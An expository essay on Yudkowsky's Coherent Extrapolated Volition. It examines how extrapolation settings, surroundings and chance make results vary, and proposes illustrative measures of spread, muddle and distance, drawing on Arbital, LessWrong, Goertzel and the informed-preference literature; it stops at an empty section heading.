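# Measuring how much extrapolated volition varies, and when an AI should decline to act on it

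## What extrapolated volition is and why its results may vary

Extrapolated volition is what a person would want under stated idealized conditions, such as knowing more or thinking for longer, rather than what they choose now. The term comes from AI alignment, the field concerned with making AI systems pursue what people actually want. *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) proposed that a superintelligence (an AI far more capable than any human) should work out what humanity would want with more knowledge, more thought and a longer shared history, and act on the extrapolated wishes that agree with each other. Under this proposal, known as CEV, the AI would follow those wishes instead of its programmers' favorite moral principles or people's requests of the moment.

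The wiki page *normative extrapolated volition*, on the discussion forum LessWrong, lists related older ideas in moral philosophy, including reflective equilibrium and ideal advisor theories. Reflective equilibrium is John Rawls and Nelson Goodman's method of adjusting principles and particular judgments until they fit together. The ideal advisor theories of John Harsanyi and Peter Railton tie a person's good to what a better-informed version of that person would want.

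These idealized conditions are all imprecise. "More thought" could mean a week or fifty years, alone or with others, and what a person would end up wanting could depend on which is meant. Before acting on one of these answers, an AI would need to know how much the others differ from it and how large a difference should stop it from acting.

### Fred and the two boxes

Fred wants a diamond that is in one of two boxes, A or B. He guesses A and asks for it, but the diamond is in B. Yudkowsky calls Fred's choice of box A his "decision" and the sense in which he wants box B his "volition". A helper who knows where the diamond is does not help Fred by giving him box A, even though he asked for it.

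Yudkowsky gives several reasons why not. Fred would be disappointed on opening A, and he would predictably look back and wish he had chosen B. He wanted the box with the diamond in it, and A was only his guess. Had he known one more fact, where the diamond was, he would have picked B. These reasons all lead to the same box here, but in other cases they can lead to different answers. For example, someone might be happier with a comforting falsehood but would choose the truth if they knew the facts. Defining volition by later happiness then gives a different answer from defining it by informed choice, so the choice of definition already affects the result.

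The boxes are an easy case because learning about box B barely changes Fred. In Yudkowsky's harder case, Fred is a hunter-gatherer who has never heard of artificial intelligence, and the question is what his volition would be on the code of a safe and beneficial AI. To answer, Fred would need years of education, new skills, views on moral questions he cannot yet pose, and perhaps greater intelligence. Yudkowsky notes that copies of Fred in different Everett branches (the parallel histories in the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics) would not write identical code and would probably write different AIs, so extrapolating from the same Fred would give several answers. Some of his wishes are more stable. For example, Fred doesn't need to know what a paperclip or a solar system is to object to someone turning the solar system into paperclips.

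### What goes into the procedure and what comes out

An extrapolation procedure is the full set of steps that turns a model of a person into that person's extrapolated volition. Yudkowsky calls it the "dynamic". Its inputs are knowledge of the person, either a complete readout of the brain's state or an approximate model of the mind, and whatever else the AI knows, such as which box holds the diamond. Its output is an interpretation of what the person wants. He describes the steps in between only as "something complicated". He points out that calling a procedure volition-extrapolation doesn't ensure that it finds what a person wants, since someone could give that name to imagining Fred replaced by a potted plant and decoding the waving of its leaves.

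When a reader asked how the extrapolation would work, he described reaching into someone's mind, inserting new knowledge, having the person sit and think for a year, and seeing what opinions they held after fifty years of growing up. The AI would estimate the result, much as it would estimate any other fact, without having to do any of this. What the person would think is therefore a factual question, but only once somebody has specified which upgrades to perform, for how long and in what order.

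An idealization parameter is any setting of this kind that someone could reasonably have chosen differently. A run is one execution of the procedure with all settings and chance events fixed, so repeating it gives the same answer. An ensemble is a set of runs that differ in their settings, simulated surroundings or starting state.

### The clauses of CEV and the settings inside them

Yudkowsky's definition, which he gave in what he called poetic terms, starts with the condition that we "knew more". For Fred and the boxes, this means adding one fact, so there is no choice to make. For larger questions, someone must decide which facts to add. Under the later definition in *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, an entry in the online alignment reference Arbital, people would know everything the AI knew. No human memory could hold that much, so someone would also have to choose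 how to enlarge a person's memory without turning them into someone else. The entry concedes that even the words "know more" seem complicated and value-laden.

Yudkowsky illustrated "thought faster" with a plan to reach a banana using an elaborate system of ropes and sticks, when another week's thought would reveal a simple way that needs three ropes and a teddy bear. He then extended the phrase, by his own account arbitrarily, to cover thinking smarter, with more neurons or computing power. Anyone applying the clause must therefore choose at least how long the person thinks and how their thinking is enhanced. Another choice comes from the condition on LessWrong that the person should hear more arguments only "so long as the arguments weren't hacking my brain". A rotating pattern of pixels, for example, might change a mind without giving it any reason to change. The remedy on LessWrong is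 to use the conditions that we ourselves would endorse for telling valid arguments from ones that merely change our minds. But a person's view of an argument may differ before and after hearing it, and someone has to choose which view counts.

The third clause, "were more the people we wished we were", concerns character. Suppose Fred decides to murder Steve and says he wants to protect others, but in fact he simply hates Steve. Fred also believes that hatred never justifies killing, and he hopes one day to become a celestial being of pure energy who hates no one. His hope to be free of hatred grows stronger over the years, even after he stops believing in celestial beings. If we reduce the hatred in our model of Fred, he rejects the murder with horror, so Yudkowsky leaves the murder out of Fred's volition. This conclusion, though easy to accept, depends on letting Fred's wish about his own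 character override his wish about Steve, and on how much hatred we choose to remove. Arbital acknowledges more generally that extra self-control raises the question of which parts of the self should control which others.

This clause can increase or decrease the variation. If someone is unsure what kind of person to become, that doubt may affect hundreds or millions of later decisions. But someone torn between Detroit and Salt Lake City might predictably move to Australia if he were nicer.

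The last condition is that we "had grown up farther together". Yudkowsky did not want to extrapolate the person you would become by making all your decisions alone in a padded cell, because people live among others and social life can make them kinder. The settings for this condition include who is present, for how many years, and what culture they share. He suggested leaving out some influences, such as the search for the most appealing trash-talk TV show. This is reasonable, but deciding what to leave out is another choice.

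The difficulty remains even if Fred's volition chooses the settings for extrapolating Fred, as the clause "extrapolated as we wish that extrapolated" might allow. Yudkowsky did intend something like this. The programmers would supply only an initial procedure, good enough to find out what procedure humanity would prefer, and the preferred procedure would replace it. But he also saw that the evaluation cannot be circular. One can ask what definition of wisdom Fred would choose if he knew more, and then what that wiser Fred would choose, but the process has to start somewhere. Satisfactory starting points might all converge on about the same place, or they might lead to different attractors, which are end states that endorse themselves and that many starting points lead to. He did not claim to know which. An end state's approval of its own history is weak evidence in its favor, because every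 self-consistent end state approves of itself.

### Three reasons why two runs differ

Suppose an AI extrapolates Fred's volition on whether to keep chimpanzees in cages, a practice that Yudkowsky suggested later generations might see as a crime. Fred approves in a run where he thinks for a year, but objects in a run where he thinks for fifty years. The answers differ because someone set a different thinking time for each run.

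Even when the procedure stays the same, the result can vary with the people the simulated Fred meets. In one run he grows up beside a neighbor who loves animals, in another beside a neighbor who sells them, and the two Freds reach opposite views. This difference may reflect a real fact about Fred, that his opinions depend on whom he meets.

Finally, even with the same procedure and the same neighbors, changing one digit in the scan of Fred's brain, or the program's random seed, could change the result. Two runs could stay nearly identical for a long time, until in one of them Fred misses a conversation, a friendship never forms, and thirty years later he holds the opposite view. Yudkowsky expected this kind of sensitivity. He wrote that a bird chirping in the programmers' window might alter the destiny of humankind, and he thought that quantum events alone ruled out a perfect prediction of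 any person.

These causes are sometimes hard to tell apart. Somebody has to specify the simulated neighbors, and a change from 365 days of reflection to 366 is formally a change of setting, though it works like a disturbance. A useful test is whether anyone could have a reason to prefer one value to the other. People can argue about whether a year is long enough for reflection, but nobody has a reason to prefer one random seed to another, so a result that changes with the seed can only be reported as a range. The AI Yudkowsky proposed was supposed to produce such a range, and he called a wide one "spread", meaning that the volition is unpredictable, intractable or random.

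Some errors would not appear as differences between runs. Yudkowsky worried that if the AI must avoid creating simulations so detailed that they are themselves conscious, its coarser models might have systematic biases. Every run would then be biased in the same direction, and they could all agree on a wrong answer.

Disagreement between people is different from variation in one person's extrapolated volition. If a hundred runs of Fred all oppose the cages and a hundred runs of Steve all favor them, neither man's volition varies, but the two conflict. Yudkowsky's definition of coherence requires strong agreement among many people's volitions, each of which must also be free of spread and of "muddle", his word for self-contradiction. He gives the example of an approximate extrapolation that might give 99% confidence that a perfect one would find between 78% and 82% of people agreeing on some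 proposition. That about a fifth of people would not agree is a fact about humanity, while the four-point range is uncertainty about the extrapolation, which better modeling could narrow without changing how many people agree.

He also thought a whole population might be far easier to predict than any one member. That is plausible for small disturbances, which push different people in different directions and so hardly move the total. It is much less plausible for settings, such as how long people reflect. If longer reflection makes nearly everyone less religious, or more so, adding more people doesn't cancel the effect. And because the simulated people grow up together, a chance event that starts a movement could shift millions of them at once.

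Extrapolating volition also requires choosing whom to include. Arbital recommends including all living humans, but not the dead or other mammals, partly because this is a simple line that people could agree on. A commenter on the page replied that one could just as well weight people by their present influence, or count everyone who has ever lived, and that none of these options is obvious enough to settle the question.

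### Whose answer it is

Yudkowsky wanted CEV to keep the programmers from imposing their own values on the future. Arbital gives the example of the ancient Greeks, who would have asked for glorious deaths in battle if they had built a superintelligence and given it their values directly. But if the result of CEV depends on an arbitrary setting, it still reflects whoever chose the setting. Suppose the Greeks build a CEV instead, and the result glorifies death in battle after ten years of simulated reflection but not after a hundred. If they choose ten, they still impose their values on the future, possibly without anyone intending it.

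Yudkowsky measured this kind of influence in bits. If a first attempt at CEV gave a terrible result, he would allow the programmers perhaps three tries in all, "equating to 1.6 bits of influence over the future". A bit is the information in one choice between two equal options, so a free choice among *n* different outcomes is worth log₂ *n* bits, and log₂ 3 is about 1.6. Flipping through sixteen solutions, which he thought one should be extremely reluctant to do, would be worth 4 bits. These figures hold only if every try gives a different outcome. If all the candidates agree, choosing among them gives no influence, so measuring how much the results vary also measures the chooser's power. Ten innocent-looking yes-or-no settings make 1,024 combinations, which are worth 10 bits if every combination gives a different outcome.

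Setting the random seeds by chance can keep anyone from choosing the outcome. Yudkowsky joked that he would roll thirteen dice to set them and then auction the dice on eBay. That would be fair, but an outcome that depended on the dice would reflect humanity's wishes no more than the programmers'.

Yudkowsky's more serious answer was that some influence is unavoidable, because "the decision to hand decisions to humanity is still a decision", and that several different end states would be acceptable so long as each was a good place to live. This is persuasive when the end states differ over pizza toppings, Arbital's standard example of something on which wishes need not agree, but less so when they differ over what makes a place good to live in. Each may then be best by its own standard, and someone must choose the standard by which they all count as acceptable. Yudkowsky did not want the AI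 to settle such cases itself. In a remark quoted on LessWrong, he said it should act only on the coherent parts of a volition and keep the options open where there are several attractors. When the result became too chaotic to extrapolate, the AI was to stop safely.

### The status of the proposal

Nobody has run CEV. Yudkowsky wrote in 2004 that he was describing what he wanted, not how to build it, and that anyone trying to write it as an ordinary computer program would be "a thousand lightyears beyond hopeless". According to LessWrong, we also "can't run the extrapolation process" for a single person.

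The essay's author considered it a draft and called it "already obsolete" when he published it, two days after writing it. He had confused a procedure for finding out what humanity wants with a pleasant arrangement for humanity to live under, and he now thought that his rules linking the AI's influence to the degree of coherence belonged mainly to the arrangement. He also called his measures of variation "ad hoc" and said he might scrap CEV altogether in 2005.

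Yudkowsky later scaled back his plans for coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) without abandoning it. According to Arbital, CEV is a goal for a project's second AI, and the first should be a Task AGI, a general system that performs limited jobs. CEV would involve an open-ended mission carried out without supervision, a recursive definition, and terms that are themselves hard to specify, so getting it right on the first attempt seemed improbable. In a signed 2023 note, Yudkowsky went further and wrote that it probably wasn't a good idea for humans of present intelligence to try CEV at all, even with a long time to deliberate.

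Recent alignment work mostly avoids the problem. *Positive Alignment* (2026) treats CEV as a historical precursor and does not assume that human flourishing extrapolates to a coherent endpoint. *Position* (2026) proposes that AI systems meet a fixed minimum standard of accuracy, honesty, competence and lawfulness, and objects that CEV "requires solving the whole extrapolation problem". Neither paper tests how much an extrapolation would vary. Because there is no working extrapolation procedure to test, anyone who wants to measure this variation has to start with stand-ins: people who deliberate, formal models of reflection, and language models.

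## The three original criteria of spread, muddle and distance

Yudkowsky proposed distance as a third quantity, besides spread and muddle, for grading an extrapolated volition before an AI acts on it. Distance measures how hard it would be to explain the volition to the person it was extrapolated from.

He explained spread and muddle with a banana. If Fred would predictably want a banana tomorrow, or predictably not want one, there is no spread. If the best available prediction is that he has a 30% chance of wanting one, his volition is spread over two outcomes. Muddle occurs if Fred would not want the banana after getting it, but would complain indignantly if he didn't get it. His behavior is then perfectly predictable, but there is no way to please him. The boxes from the previous section can produce muddle too. Fred is muddled if he refuses to consider that the diamond might be in box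 B, refuses to discuss what should happen if he is wrong, and is still bewildered when box A turns out to be empty.

Distance has four grades. Ground zero is Fred's actual decision. A short-distance volition is one he would readily agree with if someone explained it, such as taking box B. A medium-distance volition would seem obvious to him only after long education and argument. The present Fred finds a long-distance volition incomprehensible, which is different from finding it outrageous. Yudkowsky thought that people helping a friend should stay at short distance, because humans extrapolate each other badly and are too fond of meddling. If Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, they should accept his decision.

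How distant a volition is depends on what Fred is used to as well as on what he would want. If Fred's hatred of Steve diminished, he would repudiate the murder, and Yudkowsky counts this as a medium-distance volition. But he suspected that if people routinely modified their own minds, we would treat it as a short-distance one, much like what Fred would want if he learned where the diamond is.

He expected to replace these ad hoc quantities with "more elegant first principles". No later work appears to have done this directly, and the Arbital entry on CEV doesn't use the three terms. The closest attempt at something measurable is *Coherent Aggregated Volition* (2010), in which the AI researcher Ben Goertzel proposed a variant of CEV without the extrapolation. His method searches for one set of goals and beliefs that is logically consistent, compact, similar on average to what people hold now,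 and well supported by evidence. Consistency is roughly the opposite of muddle, and similarity to present views the opposite of distance. Nothing corresponds to spread, because the method doesn't predict anyone's future self.

Goertzel recognized the problem that spread describes. He pointed out that an inconsistent Fred could turn into many different future Freds, depending on his surroundings and the sometimes chaotic workings of his mind, and that the result of averaging them would depend on the kind of average used. His method also has many adjustable parameters, which he considered an advantage because thoughtful people could produce a family of answers and argue over them. That is reasonable if people are going to have the argument, but it doesn't help much when an AI has to act on one of the answers.

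### Where the three come apart

Suppose Fred's appetite tomorrow depends on a coin he will toss at breakfast. His volition has a lot of spread, because the toss could go either way. It has no muddle, because he will be content with either result, and hardly any distance, because he would agree that the habit was his if someone described it to him today.

Steve always rejects a banana when he gets one and always complains when he doesn't, so his volition is muddled. It has no spread, because everyone who knows him can predict this, and no distance, because he admits it himself.

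The final example is the hunter-gatherer Fred. In every run, after years of studying mathematics and computing, he insists that an AI's code include one particular check, and he never regrets it. His volition on this point is predictable and consistent, but today's Fred couldn't understand it.

An AI would have to do something different in each case. It could wait for the coin and start teaching the hunter-gatherer, but neither waiting nor teaching would help Steve much.

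Reducing muddle can also increase distance. Goertzel described experiments with a probabilistic reasoning program called PLN, in which he started from an inconsistent set of beliefs and repaired it by repeatedly replacing one belief with another that fitted the rest better. Sometimes the result was very different from the original set, even though a consistent set existed fairly close to the original. He gave no figures and conceded that this was not quite the same as CEV, so it is only an anecdote. But the mechanism is plausible, since each repair can be sensible on its own while nobody checks how far the whole set has drifted.

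### Three reasons for a 30% chance

In Yudkowsky's example, Fred's 30% chance of wanting the banana could come from quantum randomness, from facts that are settled but unknown, or from things that are too hard to compute. Yudkowsky counted all three as spread, but an AI should respond to them differently.

Perhaps Fred never wants a banana on the day after eating one, and the AI doesn't know what he ate today. Then the 30% describes the AI's ignorance, and the AI only has to find out what he ate. A second AI that had watched Fred eat would give a different figure. Or perhaps the AI knows everything relevant about Fred's brain but would need a thousand years to work out the consequences, so it uses a rougher model that gives 30%. More computing power, a better method, or waiting until tomorrow and asking Fred would help. If the answer depends on a quantum event that hasn't happened yet, there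 is nothing to find out yet. For unpredictable choices of this sort that face humanity as a whole, Yudkowsky advised leaving the options open and waiting for people to decide.

Confusing these cases could be harmful because CEV allows the answer that humanity wants nothing in particular on some question. An AI that mistook its own ignorance for real chance might give that answer when it hadn't looked hard enough.

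The 2004 definition of spread covers variation from chance and ignorance, but not from the choices of whoever designs the procedure. For example, the programmers choose how long Fred's simulated reflection lasts, so its length is not random, unknown or hard to compute. If his view of caging chimpanzees changes only with that length, each setting on its own gives no spread. The difference appears only if someone varies the length and looks at all the runs together.

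### Numbers for spread

Yudkowsky attached no numbers to his criteria. The versions given here are illustrations, not his, and each of them fails somewhere.

Spread can be measured by variance or entropy. Let *p* be the chance that Fred wants the banana. If wanting it counts as 1 and not wanting it as 0, the variance is *p*(1 − *p*), which is 0.21 when *p* = 0.3. The entropy, which is how much someone would learn on average by finding out the answer, is −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*), or about 0.88 bits for the same *p*. Both are zero when the answer is certain and highest when *p* = 0.5, where the variance is 0.25 and the entropy is 1 bit.

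Another option is the average distance between two independent outputs under the same conditions, which *Decision Making Needs Uncertainty Quantification [Lecture Notes]* (2026) uses to measure an AI agent's consistency. If two runs have distance 1 when they disagree about the banana and 0 when they agree, the average is 2 × 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.42, twice the variance.

With more than two outcomes, the measures can rank cases differently. Suppose Fred has a 90% chance of wanting one thing, with the other 10% divided evenly among a thousand different wishes. The entropy is about 1.47 bits, compared with 1 bit for a coin toss between two wishes. But two runs would disagree only 19% of the time, compared with 50% for the coin toss. The disagreement rate better fits Yudkowsky's verbal definition, in which spread arises when several outcomes are "possible and probable", because none of the thousand wishes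 is probable. Variance can't be used here because wishes are not numbers.

More seriously, entropy and the simple disagreement rate give an even split between two pizza toppings the same score as an even split between caging chimpanzees and freeing them. The approach in *Decision Making Needs Uncertainty Quantification [Lecture Notes]* can avoid this because it works with any measure of distance between outputs, but someone has to choose the measure.

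A low number is also easy to get by cheating. According to the same notes, an agent can be consistent without performing worse whenever one of its best policies always takes the same action in the same situation. That helps someone building an agent. But if an AI simulated the same coin toss every time it extrapolated Fred, it would get the same answer in every run, even though the real Fred would still have a 30% chance of wanting the banana.

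The wish to be a better person can raise or lower these numbers. Suppose Yudkowsky's man who is torn between Detroit and Salt Lake City is equally likely to pick either. Extrapolating the nicer version of him, who moves to Australia, reduces the entropy from 1 bit to zero. It probably also adds distance, since the present man may not see why Australia is relevant.

For the opposite case, suppose Fred as he is now would make a hundred decisions predictably. He also wants to be better, but he is torn evenly between becoming a gentle hermit and becoming a bold reformer, and the two would make all hundred decisions differently. Each decision then has 1 bit of entropy, but the total is also 1 bit, because the choice between hermit and reformer settles them all. An AI that measured the decisions separately and added up their entropy would get 100 bits and conclude that Fred's future was hopelessly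 unpredictable, when it needed the answer to only one hard question.

### Numbers for muddle and distance

Muddle can be measured as the share of runs in which Fred would reject both outcomes, getting the banana and not getting it. The AI has to simulate both outcomes within the same run, keeping everything else equal. If it simulates only one outcome per run, it might find that Fred rejects the banana in half the runs where he gets it and complains in half the runs where he doesn't. The muddle rate could then be zero, if he wants a banana in half of all runs and doesn't want one in the other half, or 50%, if he rejects both outcomes in half the runs and accepts either in the rest.

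Nobody can both give a real person a banana and withhold it, so one can only calculate limits on a group's muddle rate. If the group rejects one outcome at rate *a* and the other at rate *b*, its muddle rate is at least *a* + *b* − 1 and at most the smaller of *a* and *b*. If the rates are 80% and 70%, for example, at least half the group is muddled.

The muddle rate can be too high. If Fred wants an apple but is offered only a banana or nothing, he will reject both, so his muddle rate is 100%, although wanting an apple isn't contradictory. He needs a better set of options. The rate can also be too low. The Fred who won't consider box B rejects B when someone offers it and rejects A once he has opened it. He never rejects both at the same moment, so a test at any one moment gives a muddle rate of zero, even though this is one of Yudkowsky's examples of muddle.

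One can measure distance by explaining the volition to the present person in steps and recording the share they accept. In the example of Steve's murder, suppose the explanation has four steps. Fred agrees that hatred never justifies killing and that he hopes to stop hating people. He denies that hatred is his real motive and that he would be horrified at himself without it. He accepts 50% of the steps, which seems about right for a medium distance.

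But the share depends on how someone divides the explanation into steps. Splitting the first step into ten small ones, all of which Fred accepts, raises the share to 11 of 13, or about 85%, without bringing him any closer to the conclusion. The share can also hide an important refusal, because if Fred accepts nineteen of twenty steps but refuses an essential one, he rejects the volition. It would be better to record how far he gets before his first refusal, and whether he refuses because he disagrees or because he doesn't understand. Otherwise the number mixes up medium and long distance, which Yudkowsky wanted to keep apart.

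The other half of his definition, the firmness of the steps, needs to be measured separately. A gullible Fred might accept every step of a mistaken explanation, so the measured distance would be zero. Firmness is how reliable the steps are, and the chance of an error grows quickly with the number of steps. If an extrapolation has twenty steps and each is independently 95% likely to be right, the chance that all of them are right is only about 36%.

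### When muddle stops an AI from helping

Arbital gives the example of someone who prefers onions to pineapple on a pizza, pineapple to mushrooms, and mushrooms to onions. No set of scores can represent these tastes, because onions would have to score higher than themselves. Behavioral economists can produce such circular preferences in people by choosing three items so that each pair draws attention to a different quality.

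A circular preference differs from an unsettled one. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) reports that many decision theorists don't think rationality requires a ranking of every pair of options. They ask only that someone could fill in the missing rankings without contradiction. If Fred has no view on onions against mushrooms, the gap is easy to fill, but adding rankings can't make circular preferences consistent.

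The standard argument against circular preferences is the money pump. The person with the circle starts with an onion slice, pays a penny to swap it for mushrooms, another to swap that for pineapple, and a third to get the onions back. They end up with the same slice and three pennies poorer. It is disputed whether gaps in a ranking expose people to the same trick. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* cites Gustafsson's argument that they do, and Petersen's rule for making choices, which protects people with incomplete preferences.

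The difference matters for measuring spread. If the AI forces an unsettled Fred to choose, he will pick onions in some runs and mushrooms in others. A Fred with a strong preference that depends on chance will do the same, but he may be upset if he gets the wrong slice, while the unsettled Fred will be happy with either.

Arbital offers four reasonable ways for a helper to respond to someone with circular preferences among three pizza toppings. The helper could give the person whatever they would pick from all three at once, give them whatever they would enjoy most, or let them choose for themselves and focus on making sure nobody has poisoned the pizza. With enough intelligence, the helper could also work out what the person would ask for after learning about circular preferences and discovering their own. It would not help to refuse to deal with the person, report an error, serve the helper's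 own favorite topping, or give pepperoni to a vegetarian because it would taste best.

The person is muddled only about how to rank three toppings. They clearly prefer unpoisoned pizza to poisoned pizza, and any of the three toppings to green peppers. The contradiction prevents the helper from finding the best topping, but the helper can still do plenty, and even a poor choice among the three would do very little harm.

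Muddle is more serious when the stakes are higher. Suppose a patient prefers dying at home to a long stay in a hospital, the hospital to a risky operation, and the operation to dying at home. If the patient can talk, a doctor can describe all three options and ask. If the patient is unconscious and someone must decide now, the patient prefers another option to each one available, and the doctor can't undo the choice. In that case muddle stops anyone from acting on the patient's volition, and the decision has to rest on something else, such as a rule for emergencies.

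Arbital attaches a condition to its fourth answer, which involves extrapolation. If the person's request would vary wildly depending on how the helper explained circular preferences to them, the helper should go back to one of the other three answers. This is already a rudimentary test of the kind an AI would need. Extrapolation can also turn muddle into spread. For example, three explanations might each leave the person with a perfectly consistent ranking but a different topping first, which would turn the muddle into log₂ 3, or about 1.6, bits of spread.

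### From one person to many

The *coherent* in coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) refers to agreement among people. A commenter on the LessWrong post *coherent extrapolated dreaming* complained that Yudkowsky was vague about the term and noted that some later discussions of CEV drop it. The 2004 definition is vague about quantities, but it requires the volitions that agree to be free of muddle and spread on the matter in question. They can be muddled or spread on other matters, so someone who is muddled about pizza toppings can still contribute to coherence about poison.

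Coherence rises as more people agree, as they feel more strongly, and as their philosophy becomes more settled. It falls as more people disagree, though muddled opposition counts for less. Yudkowsky suggests that a strong, clear preference of 10% of humanity might counter a minor, muddled preference of 60%. He gave no formula, but one could illustrate this by multiplying each group's size by its strength of feeling and by the share of its members who are not muddled. If the majority has strength 0.2 and half of it is muddled, it scores 0.6 × 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.06. A minority with full strength and no muddled members scores 0.1 × 1 × 1 = 0.1, so it outweighs the majority.

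This definition leaves out distance, which comes in later, when the AI decides how strongly to act on an agreement. Yudkowsky wanted spread, muddle and distance all to weaken a "yes" faster than a "no" in that decision.

The requirement that each person's volition be free of spread is harder to defend. Suppose a million people each independently have an 80% chance of favoring a proposal. Nobody's volition is settled, so on a strict reading there is no coherence. Yet the share in favor would almost certainly be within a tenth of a percentage point of 80%. In his answers to readers, Yudkowsky relied on this kind of predictability in whole populations, and he described the target as a "statistical aggregate", which is hard to reconcile with the definition. The vote would be almost the same if 800,000 people were certainly in favor and 200,000 were certainly opposed, but only this second population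 contains particular people whom the AI could expect to overrule.

Yudkowsky expected extrapolation to increase coherence, because some disagreements rest on errors of fact or badly solved problems and should disappear as people know more and think faster. He also argued that hatreds tend to cancel out, since each side in a feud hates the other, while the wishes of people who love everyone, like Gandhi and Martin Luther King, add up. He offered no evidence that most extrapolated people would resemble Gandhi.

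Yudkowsky was willing to let the AI look for coherence by adjusting how far it extrapolated and choosing between two orders of evaluation, as long as it tried only a few combinations and gave up if none worked. This limit makes sense because if each version of the procedure had a 5% chance of producing agreement by accident, ten independent versions would have about a 40% chance of producing it at least once.

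Weighing people by the strength of their wishes can also be dangerous. Arbital favors something like Nick Bostrom's parliamentary model, in which each view spends a limited amount of influence on the matters it cares about most, so that a small group of vegans could protect animals from an indifferent majority. But in his 2023 note on the page, Yudkowsky accepted an objection from Thomas Cederborg. Suppose that 1% of people sincerely want to create a hell for everyone else, and that this hell would be a hundred times as bad as heaven would be good. Suppose also that negotiations start from a lottery in which everyone has an equal chance of becoming dictator. The lottery is then worth 0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 100 = −0.01 to everyone else, which is worse than nothing, so they would give up almost the whole future to avoid it. None of the three criteria would weaken this group's claim, because its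 members could be predictable, consistent and easy to understand.

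## Choosing what to vary

An AI can measure the spread of Fred's volition only by running the extrapolation many times and changing something between runs. The measurement misses any variation that would come from changing what the AI keeps fixed, so the choice of what to change largely determines the measured spread. The AI can change the settings of the procedure, change the simulated surroundings, or slightly disturb the starting state.

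| Family | What changes | Values to try |
|---|---|---|
| Procedure | Facts supplied | Corrections to Fred's false beliefs; the science of his day; everything the AI knows |
| Procedure | Order of arguments | The case for cages first; the case against them first; random orders |
| Procedure | Length of reflection | One year; ten years; fifty years |
| Procedure | Who chooses Fred's improvements | Fred as he is now; each improved Fred in turn; the programmers |
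| Surroundings | Company | Nobody; his own neighbors; strangers from every country |
| Surroundings | Events | Peace and good health; a war; the death of a friend |
| Starting state | Scan of Fred's brain | One altered digit; a scan from the next day |
| Starting state | Random seed | Any number |

Choosing which facts to supply is difficult because philosophers disagree about what it takes to be informed. *Subjectivism and Idealization* (Sobel 2009) points out that Bernard Williams asked only that a person have no false beliefs, while David Lewis asked only for perfectly accurate powers of imagination. An AI using Williams's standard would correct Fred if he wrongly believed that caged chimpanzees live longer. An AI using Lewis's would give him a vivid and accurate sense of life in a cage, even if he never learned any biology. Limiting Fred to the science of his own day is also awkward.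 According to a summary by the writer Gwern in *Against utilitarianism*, Don Loeb's *Full-Information Theories of Individual Good* (1995) objects that a person's good would then depend implausibly on when they lived.

Fred could choose all his improvements today, or he could choose one, become a slightly different person, and let that person choose the next. The second method seems safer because someone who is nearly Fred approves each step, but many small steps can still end far from where they started, as they did when Goertzel tried to repair inconsistent beliefs. The order of the improvements matters too, because a Fred who gains a perfect memory before self-control may spend years going over his grudges against Steve.

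A less obvious part of the surroundings to vary is whether the simulated world contains the AI. Yudkowsky noticed that CEV's output would be one of the main forces shaping the future it had to predict, and in 2004 he was still looking for an order of calculation that avoided an infinite regress. If the AI leaves itself out, Fred grows up in a world that will never exist, but to include itself it would already need the answer it is trying to compute.

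Surroundings matter most for people whose minds are still forming. Yudkowsky argued that a six-month-old's mind doesn't contain the idea of becoming an adult, which comes from genes and parents. An AI that extrapolated only the infant's mind might produce something very strange, while one that also simulated the parents would be more likely to produce a recognizable person.

### When the route changes the judge

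The philosophical argument that the route matters comes from a debate about well-being. According to full-information accounts, what is good for a person is what they would want if they fully understood their options. In *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, Sobel (1994) argued that this approach is unworkable. One of his reasons, as he recalls in the 2009 paper, concerns first kisses. Someone who has had many kisses can't experience another the way someone who has never kissed anyone would. If Fred tried every possible first kiss, he could properly judge only one, and which one would depend on the order he tried them in.

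Gwern reconstructs the argument as a choice between two kinds of judge. A serial judge lives each possible life in turn, and its memories of earlier lives affect how it judges later ones. An amnesiac judge forgets each life before starting the next and recovers all the memories at the end. Its verdicts from the separate lives may then conflict, and someone has to decide how to weigh them. The same conflict can arise without sampling different lives. Fred at twenty and Fred at sixty would probably grow into different fully informed people, and there is no obvious reason to consult one rather than the other.

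Sobel also suggested that such a judge might go mad, or might despise the ordinary Fred so much that it wished him dead. Gwern dismisses both ideas as anthropomorphism. That objection is fair if the AI only calculates what Fred would prefer, but less convincing if it simulates Fred, because an accurate simulation would react as a human does.

Rosati (1995) asks whether a person can evaluate their options from any standpoint outside the lives that those options lead to. Norlin (1995), reviewing her article, illustrates the difficulty by comparing a choice of ice cream with a choice of life. Someone who picks licorice over peach has the same tastes afterward, but someone choosing between a life of sympathetic attention to others and a life of obtuseness is also choosing which sensibilities to develop. A judge who could fully appreciate both lives would have to be so changeable that they had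 no personality left with which to prefer either. Norlin thinks Rosati shows only that imagining such a judge leads to difficulties, not that one is impossible, and suggests that a more modest account might avoid them by giving people only the information they can take in.

Ice cream also shows how a tester can deal with order. In Sobel's careful taste test, the taster cleanses their palate between flavors and is equally hungry for each one. The testers also vary the order, so that a lingering taste of toothpaste doesn't always spoil the same flavor. Four flavors have 24 possible orders, but four orders are enough to put each flavor first once. Order is a nuisance here, and averaging over the orders removes its effect. If Rosati is right, this method doesn't work for lives, because the first life changes the person who judges the second. An average would then mix the opinions of several different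 people.

Several replies to Sobel and Rosati lower the demands on the judge. In theses that Gwern summarizes, Stephen Campbell proposes comparing lives in pairs, with points to resolve ties and cycles, and accepts a ranking that is accurate but not perfectly precise. Anton Tupa argues that one can assess a life without living it, because knowing what something is like isn't a value judgment. In *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, Beaulieu answers Rosati's worry that an account built on Fred's present motives can't tell him what kind of person to be. Beaulieu counts Fred's ideals among his motives, so Fred's hope to be free of hatred would help guide the extrapolation.

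Gwern's own reply is that the judge doesn't have to be perfect. If lives can be arbitrary computer programs, Rice's theorem implies that no judge could evaluate every one correctly. But the same argument would defeat any moral system, so Gwern concludes that perfection is too much to demand.

Another reply is to give each life to a separate copy of Fred, so that nobody has to forget anything, and let the copies vote and bargain as in Bostrom's parliament. But then no copy knows all the lives, and each may overrate its own. Someone also has to choose the members, and if most possible lives would drive Fred insane, most members chosen at random would probably be insane.

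Philosophers still disagree about whether such repairs succeed. For example, Fumagalli (2025) gives a qualified defense of theories of this kind in *A Defence of Informed Preference Satisfaction Theories of Welfare*. But the replies mostly justify accepting a rough answer, and an AI would still have to vary the order to find out how rough it is. Experiments on people can partly test the same effect.

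### Whether the answers fan out

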